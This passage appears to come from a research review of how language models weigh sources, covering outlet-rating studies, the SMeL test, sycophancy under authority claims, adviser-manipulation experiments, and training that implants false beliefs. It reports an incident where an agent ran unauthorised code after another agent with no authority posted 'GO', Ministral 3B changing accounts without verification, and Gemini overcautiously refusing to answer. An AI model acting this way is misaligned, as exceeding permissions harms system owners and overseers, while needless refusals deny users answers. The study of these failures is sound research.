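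The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85–97% of the outlets it calls unreliable. They agreed with it less often on reliable outlets, 33% of which GPT-4o mini called unreliable. Loru and colleagues also used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates credibility at three levels. The models matched its high and low ratings more than 90% of the time but disagreed about the middle level, where GPT-4o mini called 75% of the outlets unreliable and Gemini 52%.

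The models could have reached this agreement without following the experts' method. A homepage seldom shows how an outlet handles corrections, so the models must have used other information. The keywords they gave for reliable outlets included "local news" and "neutral tone", while those for unreliable ones included "sensationalism", "deep state" and the names of American presidents. All three models were also substantially more likely to call a reliable outlet unreliable if it leaned right.

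A model that uses political language as a shortcut would naturally make that error. In this sample, right-leaning keywords appeared almost exclusively with outlets that the models called unreliable. If such language does correlate with unreliability, the shortcut will often match the experts' judgments, but it will misjudge careful outlets that write about the same topics. The flip rule misjudges honest scorekeepers for the same reason. However, a model's keywords may not have determined its rating. The model may instead have recognised the outlet and recalled its reputation, and Loru and colleagues report no test that swaps the outlets' names while leaving the text unchanged.

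*The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025), short for Synthetic Media Literacy, examined whether models act on such judgments. GPT-4o wrote documents about fictional agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica and the New York Times to fan fiction and 4chan, an anonymous forum. Each document had a matching web address, and the prompt instructed the models to ignore untrustworthy sources.

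There were three tasks. In the first, only an unreliable document contained the answer, and the model was supposed to say it didn't know. In the second, a reliable document contradicted an unreliable one. In the third, the model had to write a summary without using the unreliable document. The table gives the error rates when 4chan was the unreliable source and Britannica the reliable one.

| Model | 4chan alone | Britannica contradicts 4chan | Summary from both |
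|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5% | 18.3% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 10.3% | 19.7% |
| o4-mini | 95.8% | 1.3% | 23.7% |
| o3 | 99.2% | 1.3% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.3% | 2.7% | 6.7% |

OpenAI's o3 almost always chose Britannica over 4chan, but almost always repeated 4chan's claim when it had no other source. It could rank the sources but didn't treat the weaker one as too weak to use. These models had instructions to abstain, so the result is at least a failure to follow them. Without such instructions, a listener who needs a best guess might reasonably accept 4chan's claim.

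In the summaries, Gemini sometimes wrote in its reasoning that a source was fiction and then used it anyway. In one case it identified a fan fiction story as creative writing, but its summary included a grant programme that only the story mentioned. When asked directly, all the tested models could say which sources were better. So the gap between recognising a good source and relying on it also appears with realistic documents.

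Style and web address always changed together, so the test can't show which of them the models used. Ahdritz and Kleiman also tried 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, and inserted a trivial contradiction into each pair, such as one about the colour of a politician's shirt. GPT-4o's error rate was 28.8% on these pairs, compared with 20.3% on the artificial documents. The real articles were more alike in style, so style may have helped GPT-4o with the artificial ones.

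Gemini's error rate rose from 9.3% to 24.0%, mostly because it answered "I don't know" 22% of the time and this counted as an error. It therefore gave the unreliable site's answer in at most about 2% of cases. When asked to explain, it usually said Reuters was more trustworthy. Abstaining was overcautious, though an unreliable site could well get a shirt colour right.

### When a name is legitimate evidence

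Relying on a source's name can be reasonable. In Schuster and colleagues' experiment, the model has two equally plausible dates of birth and no track record for either source. The researchers matched each agency to the type of entity, so the source for a person's date of birth is a civil registry. The registry is probably more accurate than an unknown account, and a model that ignored this would discard the only useful information it had. The researchers don't claim that their ranking is right or wrong, but they note that it depends on the subject. They cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper Pravda.

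A source's name should count for less as better evidence of its reliability comes in. Suppose a listener starts by treating a registry as if it had got nine out of ten reports right, and an unknown account as if it had got one out of two right. If each then gets three out of ten checked reports right, adding these to the starting figures gives expected reliabilities of 12/20, or 60%, for the registry and 4/12, or 33%, for the account. If each instead gets 30 out of 100 right, the figures are 35% and 30%, and the name hardly matters.

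None of the experiments on names described here gives a prestigious source a poor track record, so they can't show whether models would trust such a source less. The urn game of Arnold and colleagues gives some reason to think they would, because descriptions of a participant's race lost most of their influence once the models could check the reports.

Who supplies the name also matters. In the tables, the prompt attributes a record to a registry and gives no reason to doubt it. In a conversation, users may describe themselves as experts or cite a textbook, and both claims are easy to invent. Basta and colleagues tested such claims on seven models. Five gave in more readily when the user cited a textbook without saying what it contained than when the user simply disagreed, and four became worse at distinguishing right users from wrong ones.

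DeepSeek-V3.2 and the three Ministral models got worse at telling when the user was right, even though the citations could have helped them. The textbooks were real when the user was right and fabricated when the user was wrong, so a model that recognised the real ones could have improved. These four models seem to have responded to the presence of a citation and not to whether the book exists.

Claims of authority had much less influence when the models had a reliable way to check them. In a second experiment by Basta and colleagues, the models acted as customer-support agents who could change a customer's email address only if a system message confirmed the customer's identity. Across 960 conversations each, five of the seven models never made the change without valid verification, and they made it for at least 98% of verified customers. Llama 3.3 70B was one of the five, although in the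 first experiment it had given in to mistaken users in 96–100% of conversations. In the second, it had an explicit rule and a trustworthy record, so it didn't have to judge the user.

The smallest model, Ministral 3B, did make unauthorised changes, in 58 conversations. Of these, 45 included a claim of authority. The model made unauthorised changes in 36% of its unverified conversations with such a claim, compared with at most 5% for any other kind of pressure.

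### What a source stands to gain

Motives are more direct evidence of honesty than names or past accuracy, because they suggest what a source would lie about. For example, when Joan is selling a Japanese print, she has a reason to mislead only in statements that help the sale.

A simple model makes this precise. A seller knows whether a product is good. With probability m she recommends it regardless, and otherwise she tells the truth. She always recommends a good product and recommends a bad one with probability m, so her recommendation multiplies the odds that the product is good by

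1/m

With m = 0.5, the seller's recommendation raises a listener's belief that the product is good from 50% to 67%. If she says the product is bad, it certainly is, because in this model she never lies against her own interest. If half of all products are good, she is right 75% of the time. A listener who knew only that figure and treated all her reports alike would triple the odds that the product is good after praise and divide them by 3 after criticism, and so would trust her praise too much and her criticism too little.

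*Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* by Wu and colleagues (2025) is the main study of whether models reason like this. According to Robinson and colleagues, it found that models can take other people's incentives into account almost optimally in controlled settings, but do so less well on realistic material such as online advertising. Similarly, in Pradhan and Goley's workplace chats, oblique hints that a source had a stake in the answer hardly changed the models' estimates. Both results suggest that models may overlook a motive when nobody draws attention to it.

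### Advisers with hidden aims

Robinson and colleagues tested a harder case, in which the agent doesn't know what the adviser wants. One task used the online listings. The others were to download a pirated game without reaching a page with a virus and to choose which of four code changes to accept. The prompt described the advice as a suggestion from an external adviser and gave no hint of a motive, so an agent could detect bad intent only by noticing that the advice was bad.

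Alone, the models solved between 67% and 74% of the tasks on average. Helpful advice raised this by 19.9 percentage points, and misleading advice lowered it by about twice as much. The researchers tried two remedies. In one, they warned the agent that the advice might be helpful or manipulative and told it to follow the advice only if it seemed correct. The other was a program, which they call a vigilance harness, that stops the advice from influencing the agent's own reasoning.

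The harness queries the model three times in separate contexts. In one, the model extracts the action the adviser recommends. In another, it rates that action from −1 to 1 without the adviser's message in the context, and in the third it chooses an action without any advice. The harness combines the rating v with an estimate λ of how useful the adviser is. It follows the adviser only if λ exceeds τ, the agent's estimated success rate on its own.

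With the published settings, and λ starting at 0.5, a favourable rating of the first piece of advice changes the estimate to

λ = 0.5 + 0.25·v²

Even a perfect rating therefore raises λ only to 0.75. An agent with a success rate of 70% follows the first piece of advice only if v is above 0.89, but the models rated helpful advice at 0.54 on average. Choosing a listing or a code change takes one decision, so in those tasks the harness should rarely follow advice that the agent disagrees with.

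The results support this. The next table shows how much performance differed from that of an agent working alone. The last row follows by definition.

| Treatment of the advice | Misleading advice | Helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | −40.6 points | +19.9 points |
| Warning | −22.5 points | +4.3 points |
| Vigilance harness | −4.2 points | +2.7 points |
| Ignoring all advice | 0 | 0 |

Robinson and colleagues say that the harness largely retains the benefits of good advice, but on average it kept less than 3 of the 20 points of benefit. Agents using it got almost the same results as if they had never read the advice. That is useful when advisers are dangerous, but it isn't evidence that the agents became better at telling honest advisers from dishonest ones. With so few tasks, small differences between the remedies are also uncertain.

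The same weakness appeared in a real incident with more at stake. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. Robinson and colleagues describe one agent that had reasoned it should not do unauthorised harm. Another agent, which had no authority to give permission, then posted "GO" on a shared message board. The first agent wrote that "the GO authorization arrived" and ran unauthorised code.

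### Correction and manipulation

A user who disputes an answer may be correcting a mistake or trying to mislead. In their first experiment, Basta and colleagues selected questions that a model answered the same way four times. They had a user argue for a wrong answer where the model was right, and for the right answer where the model was wrong. The wording was the same in both cases except for the answers and the cited textbooks.

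The two GPT-6 models were best at telling correct challenges from incorrect ones, with z(H) − z(F) between 1.5 and 1.8. The Ministral models and DeepSeek stayed below 0.9 under every kind of pressure. The GPT-6 models gave in to a wrong user in at most 25% of conversations. All the other models accepted correct challenges at least 79% of the time, but they also accepted many incorrect ones.

Since the users phrased right and wrong challenges alike, the models could not have told them apart by the user's motives. Unless they recognised a real textbook, they had to re-examine the question or rely on how sure they were of their first answer. A model is probably less sure of its wrong answers, even those it gives consistently, and that alone would make it change its answer more often when the user is right. This is a sensible way to handle disagreement, but it is vigilance about content. A test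 of vigilance about motives would have to keep the claim fixed and vary only what the user stands to gain.

More emphatic claims made only Ministral 14B more likely to give in, and made the two GPT-6 models less likely to. These two may have treated an exaggerated claim of authority as suspicious, though the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

### Sources in deployed assistants

Audits of commercial assistants show which sources reach users. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a test of six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026, using 2,100 questions about same-day BBC reports from six regional services. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none.

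The BBC restricts automated access to its site and has threatened to sue AI companies that copy its content without permission, so a chatbot whose developer complies will rarely cite it. The chatbots' citations therefore don't show that Grok trusts the BBC and Claude doesn't. The search system also limits which sources a model can choose from. For questions in Hindi, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any other site, and their accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 88.9–91.3% for the other services. When they found the right article, they almost always gave the right answer.

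An audit therefore measures the combined effect of licensing, search and the model's own judgment. To isolate the model's judgment, researchers would have to give every chatbot the same documents and change only the names attached to them.

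## Learning during training which sources to believe

When a language model gives an invented civil registry more weight than an invented social media account, the preference must come from training, not the prompt. Training adjusted the model's parameters to predict a huge number of documents from good and bad sources. Small experiments show that training can teach a model to rely on one source more than another, but the model may learn only that a certain label marks useful text. In a later experiment, a model came to treat plausible claims as true even though the documents containing them opened with a statement that the claims were false.

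A model that judges a source within a prompt has the reports, the track record and any verified record all in front of it. During training it sees a few documents at a time, and a claim may be thousands of steps away from the evidence against it. The model can't go back and reread either one. Each document changes the parameters only slightly, so a judgment about its source can affect only how much the model learns from the document or how readily it uses what it learned. To measure this, experimenters train the model and then ask it a plain question with none of the evidence in the prompt.

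### Two news outlets that disagree

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3, training the finished model further on a small set of new texts about 60 fictional chatbots. Two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, described every chatbot differently. For example, one might say that a chatbot answers in German and the other that it replies with antonyms. For 40 of the chatbots, the texts also included unattributed descriptions that matched those of one outlet. The researchers then asked the model about the behavior of the other 20, which only the two outlets had described.

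| How often the unsourced descriptions matched TechNews | How often the model gave TechNews's description |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The model clearly learned which outlet to follow. In the last row, where neither outlet was better, the 60% could be chance or a slight initial preference for a technology outlet on chatbots. Such a preference couldn't explain the rise to 92% and above.

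The scores don't show how strongly the model favoured TechNews. If it always gave the answer it considered more likely, even a slight preference would produce a score near 100%. The model also only had to recall the descriptions. When Berglund and colleagues asked models to act on the more reliable description, for example by answering in German, the early results were inconclusive.

### Definitions with a reliable and an unreliable tag

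In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) used random strings as sources so that the model would have no initial preference among them. They fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on facts about 4,000 famous people whose names they had replaced with meaningless aliases. A definition consists of a tag, an alias and a name.

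Suppose the reliable tag is "rovant" and the unreliable one is "melkis". In the first stage of training, the data contains the definition "rovant xab Mozart" and, in separate documents, questions about xab whose answers fit Mozart, such as that xab was a composer. It also contains "melkis tud Napoleon", but the answers about tud describe a female Mexican painter. The answers agree with every rovant definition and contradict every melkis one.

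The second stage contains only new definitions, such as "rovant kol Newton" and "melkis wep Shakespeare", with no questions about kol or wep. Afterwards the researchers ask the model what kol and wep did. If the tags made no difference, it should answer "scientist" for kol as often as "writer" for wep.

The model was better at the questions about aliases with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the differences as "small but significant", and they found them consistently over 20 runs, each with new tags and aliases. The gap was larger when they asked directly for the name behind an alias, although the model gave fewer right answers overall. They call the effect implicit meta-learning, meaning that the model learned how to learn although nobody designed the training to produce this. Nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently.

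Several controls support this interpretation:

- The model learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition equally well, so it hadn't just skipped those with the unreliable tag. It made less use of them when answering questions.
- When the tags said nothing about whether a definition was correct, the model stopped distinguishing between them. The more reliable the tags were, the larger the difference.
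- When the definitions were in the prompt next to the questions, the model used them in the ordinary way, and the effect didn't appear.

As a further control, the second stage also included definitions with a third tag that the model had never seen. On the direct questions about names, the model did better with this new tag than with the reliable one, so the first stage had not simply taught it to trust the reliable tag more than an unfamiliar one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues have no explanation for this, but they note that the model did better with the reliable tag when they merged the two stages into one.

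The effect appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition, probably because models that learn "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A".

### How a tag can affect learning

A little calculus shows how a tag could have this effect. Training lowers a quantity called the loss, which is high when the model gives the actual text a low probability. Let g(d) be the gradient of the loss on a definition d, meaning the direction in which a change of the parameters raises that loss fastest. A training step on d moves the parameters by −η·g(d), where η is a small number. The loss on a related question q then changes by approximately

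−η · g(q)·g(d)

where g(q)·g(d) is the dot product of the two gradients. If they point in similar directions, learning the definition also improves the answer to the question. If they are at right angles, the model learns the definition as a string of words and its answer to the question stays the same.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured these directions for new definitions before the model had trained on them. Definitions with the reliable tag were more closely aligned with their questions than those with the unreliable tag. This is consistent with the results but doesn't explain why the first stage produces the alignment. One theory is that training on small batches causes it. The effect did shrink as the batches grew, but the model's general performance also fell, so the test is inconclusive.

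When the model answered a question about an alias, the researchers also tried to determine from its internal activity which tag the definition had carried, but they couldn't with the usual word order. The model therefore probably doesn't recall that a claim came from a bad source and then disregard it. If it keeps no usable record of the source, later evidence about the source's reliability can't change how it treats old claims. In a prompt, however, one verified record can change how the model interprets every earlier report.

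### Useful text or an honest source

Random tags have no reputation, so the model must have learned the difference between them from the training data. Every definition with the reliable tag, rovant, was true and also helped to predict the answers in other documents. A model that had learned "text after rovant is worth using" would therefore behave just like one that had learned "the author of the rovant definitions tells the truth".

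*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) favours the view that models track the honesty of sources, treating a source's reliability as a hypothesis that the model infers because it explains the training data. But a similar effect occurs where no source is unreliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues cite an experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li in which a fixed string marked the useful documents, and usefulness depended on how often documents covered the subject. Models answered questions about the marked documents better, although the mark had nothing to do with truth.

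The tags could also outweigh the evidence. In one version, definitions with the reliable tag were true 95% of the time, and those with the unreliable tag were false 95% of the time. The model then made more use of false definitions with the reliable tag than of true definitions with the unreliable one. The training data also contained five answered questions about each person, and these contradicted the false definitions, so a careful reader would have believed the answers, even though it is sensible to trust a source that is usually right.

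The evidence that the model tracks sources would be stronger if it still distinguished them without their tags. To test this, researchers could add documents stating that a Dr Ames writes the rovant definitions and a Dr Boro the melkis ones, then name the authors instead of using the tags in the second stage. A model that had only learned to respond to the tag strings would treat the two authors alike. Failure to distinguish them would prove little, however, because models of this generation were poor at combining facts from separate documents. The best model scored 9% on a task of this kind by Berglund and colleagues.

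The melkis definitions contain almost no information, since learning that tud isn't Napoleon leaves 3,999 people it could be. The best response is to ignore them, so the experiment can't show whether the model would reverse a liar's claims. A test that could show this would use other documents to sort the people into pairs, such as Newton with Shakespeare, and have the melkis definitions always name the wrong member of the pair. A model that had understood the source would read "melkis wep Shakespeare" and answer questions about wep as if wep were Newton. Small models failed to make the equivalent inference in a prompt, even when the prompt gave a source's accuracy as 1%.

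Even a successful reversal would show only that the model tracks reliability. A test of honesty would also need documents showing that the author knew the right answer when writing the wrong one.

### Trust in a tag whatever it contains

A later experiment comes close to separating usefulness from truth. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of mostly false facts. Each document followed a tag stating a fact and treated that fact as true. The tag therefore predicted the text that followed very well, although much of what it stated was false. The researchers then put new false facts in the tag and asked the model questions about them.

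In 9% of its answers, the original model acted on such a fact without mentioning the tag. This share rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and to 86% after 10,000. Training had taught the model to rely on the tag because the tag predicted text, even when the tagged text contradicted what the model had already learned. However, when challenged, the model gave up its false beliefs more easily than models trained on a single false fact.

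These percentages overstate the change in belief, because an answer that named the tag as its source counted as a failure. The original model often went along with the false fact but said where it came from. The training partly taught the model to stop attributing the claim to its source, which is the opposite of keeping track of sources.

Researchers also use real source labels in pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns from general text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes placing each document's web address before its text. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained this way needed 60 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Topic and quality labels did not speed up training in the same way. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that more finely graded quality scores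 worked about as well as addresses, and that using both didn't help further.

A web address indicates topic and style, which would help a model predict the text even if every page on the web were true, so faster learning isn't evidence that a model trusts good sites more. Labels can also hurt performance. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages and found that models trained with labels were worse at inferring the hidden properties of a text from a short prompt. A model that always receives the label may not learn to recognise a source from its writing, which it would need to do if someone removed or faked the label.

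### Documents that announce they are false

The tag experiments taught the model what each tag meant. Ordinary documents carry signs of credibility that a large model should already understand. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether these signs affect what a model learns. For each false fact, they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that treated the fact as true. The 24 facts ranged from plausible news to claims that contradict basic science, such as an inverse cube law of gravity.

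The researchers then rewrote the documents to change how credible they looked. It made no difference whether the people and institutions in them were famous, fictional or absent. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but this also made the documents more generic, so reduced credibility may not have been the reason.

Slocum and colleagues next put a warning at the top of every document, saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also identified the false parts. Both warnings weakened the model's belief in the most absurd claims but had little or no effect on its belief in the plausible ones. Yet when the model was shown such documents and asked whether they were trustworthy, it easily recognised that they were false. A model can therefore recognise a bad source and still fail to discount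 it during training, as several experiments found with sources in prompts.

The warnings may have failed because they didn't help the model predict anything. In the first stage of the tag experiment, the tag showed which definitions would fit the answers in other documents. In the experiment with warnings, nearly all the new text about a fact supported it, and nothing rewarded the model for keeping the claim separate from its other knowledge. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found something similar on a small scale when they skipped the first stage and used the words "is" and "is not" as tags. The model learned the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements when tested on the name behind an alias, but not when tested on the person's nationality or other attributes.

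One treatment prevented the false beliefs. The researchers trained the model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend that a set of false facts was true. When the instruction was removed after training, the model no longer asserted those facts. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model learned the facts as part of a role. It may also have had less need to store them, because the instruction already described them. But a similar instruction at the top of documents only weakened the beliefs, so this probably isn't the whole explanation.

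Krasheninnikov and colleagues first noticed the effect at 1 billion parameters. It grew with size among the Pythia models and also appeared in Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The results of Slocum and colleagues at 70 billion parameters don't contradict this, because the researchers never taught the model that famous institutions are right more often than unknown ones, and no source in their documents disagreed with another. The results do show that a larger model doesn't automatically apply its knowledge of credible sources to what it learns. Across models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, belief in false facts stayed level or increased with size.

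A model can repeat a false claim without relying on it elsewhere. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false documents and compared them with models trained on matched truthful ones. The models trained on false documents gave the false answer 95.8–100% of the time when asked directly, but in a card game that depended on the same facts, the false training changed their choices by only 1.7–14.4 percentage points. The models probably weren't discounting the documents as unreliable, since they accepted the claim when asked. Slocum and colleagues found that training on paraphrases of a single text was enough to change direct answers, but models applied a false fact to related problems much more often after training on many kinds of document.

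### Consistent and random errors

Training may still filter out some errors without any information about sources. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one set of texts, while in another a single false rule for each type of problem produced all the wrong solutions.

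The obvious measure is how often the model prefers the correct solution to a wrong one, but it is misleading. Suppose a model gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and spreads the other 50% evenly over ten wrong ones. The correct solution then beats each wrong one by ten to one, although the model has no preference for truth over error. Krestnikov therefore adds up all the wrong solutions that the method for generating errors could produce:

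share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong))

A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training data scores 50%.

| Type of error | 86 million parameters | 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 59.0% | 54.5–56.8% |
| One consistent false rule | 48.8% | 49.3–50.7% |

The models discounted random errors a little but did not discount the consistent false rule. The wrong solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter texts get higher probabilities, so the 48.8% doesn't indicate a preference for falsehood. With solutions of equal length, the figure was 49.3%.

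In a third set of texts for the larger models, one visible digit in the problem determined which error appeared, so a model could learn to predict the error. The share of the correct solution fell to 43.1–44.7%. The models may favor predictable errors, or they may only have become less sure of the right answer.

This is a single-author preprint, and its models are far smaller than commercial ones. Krestnikov withdrew several claims from his first version after better controls contradicted them, including the claim that models reject a false rule more strongly when its description is longer. The result for consistent rules has one exception. When a rule corrupted only the first multiplication in each solution, the correct solutions had a share of 55.6%.

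The main contrast fits the argument about matched pairs. Random errors disagree with one another, so a model can't learn a rule that predicts them. A consistent false rule is as easy to learn as the true one, and if both appear equally often, the texts contain nothing that favours the truth. A model can therefore pick up signs of lying from a source that lies at random, but there may be none to pick up if the source always lies in the same way. When both rules were consistent, the models favoured the more frequent one. They preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did.
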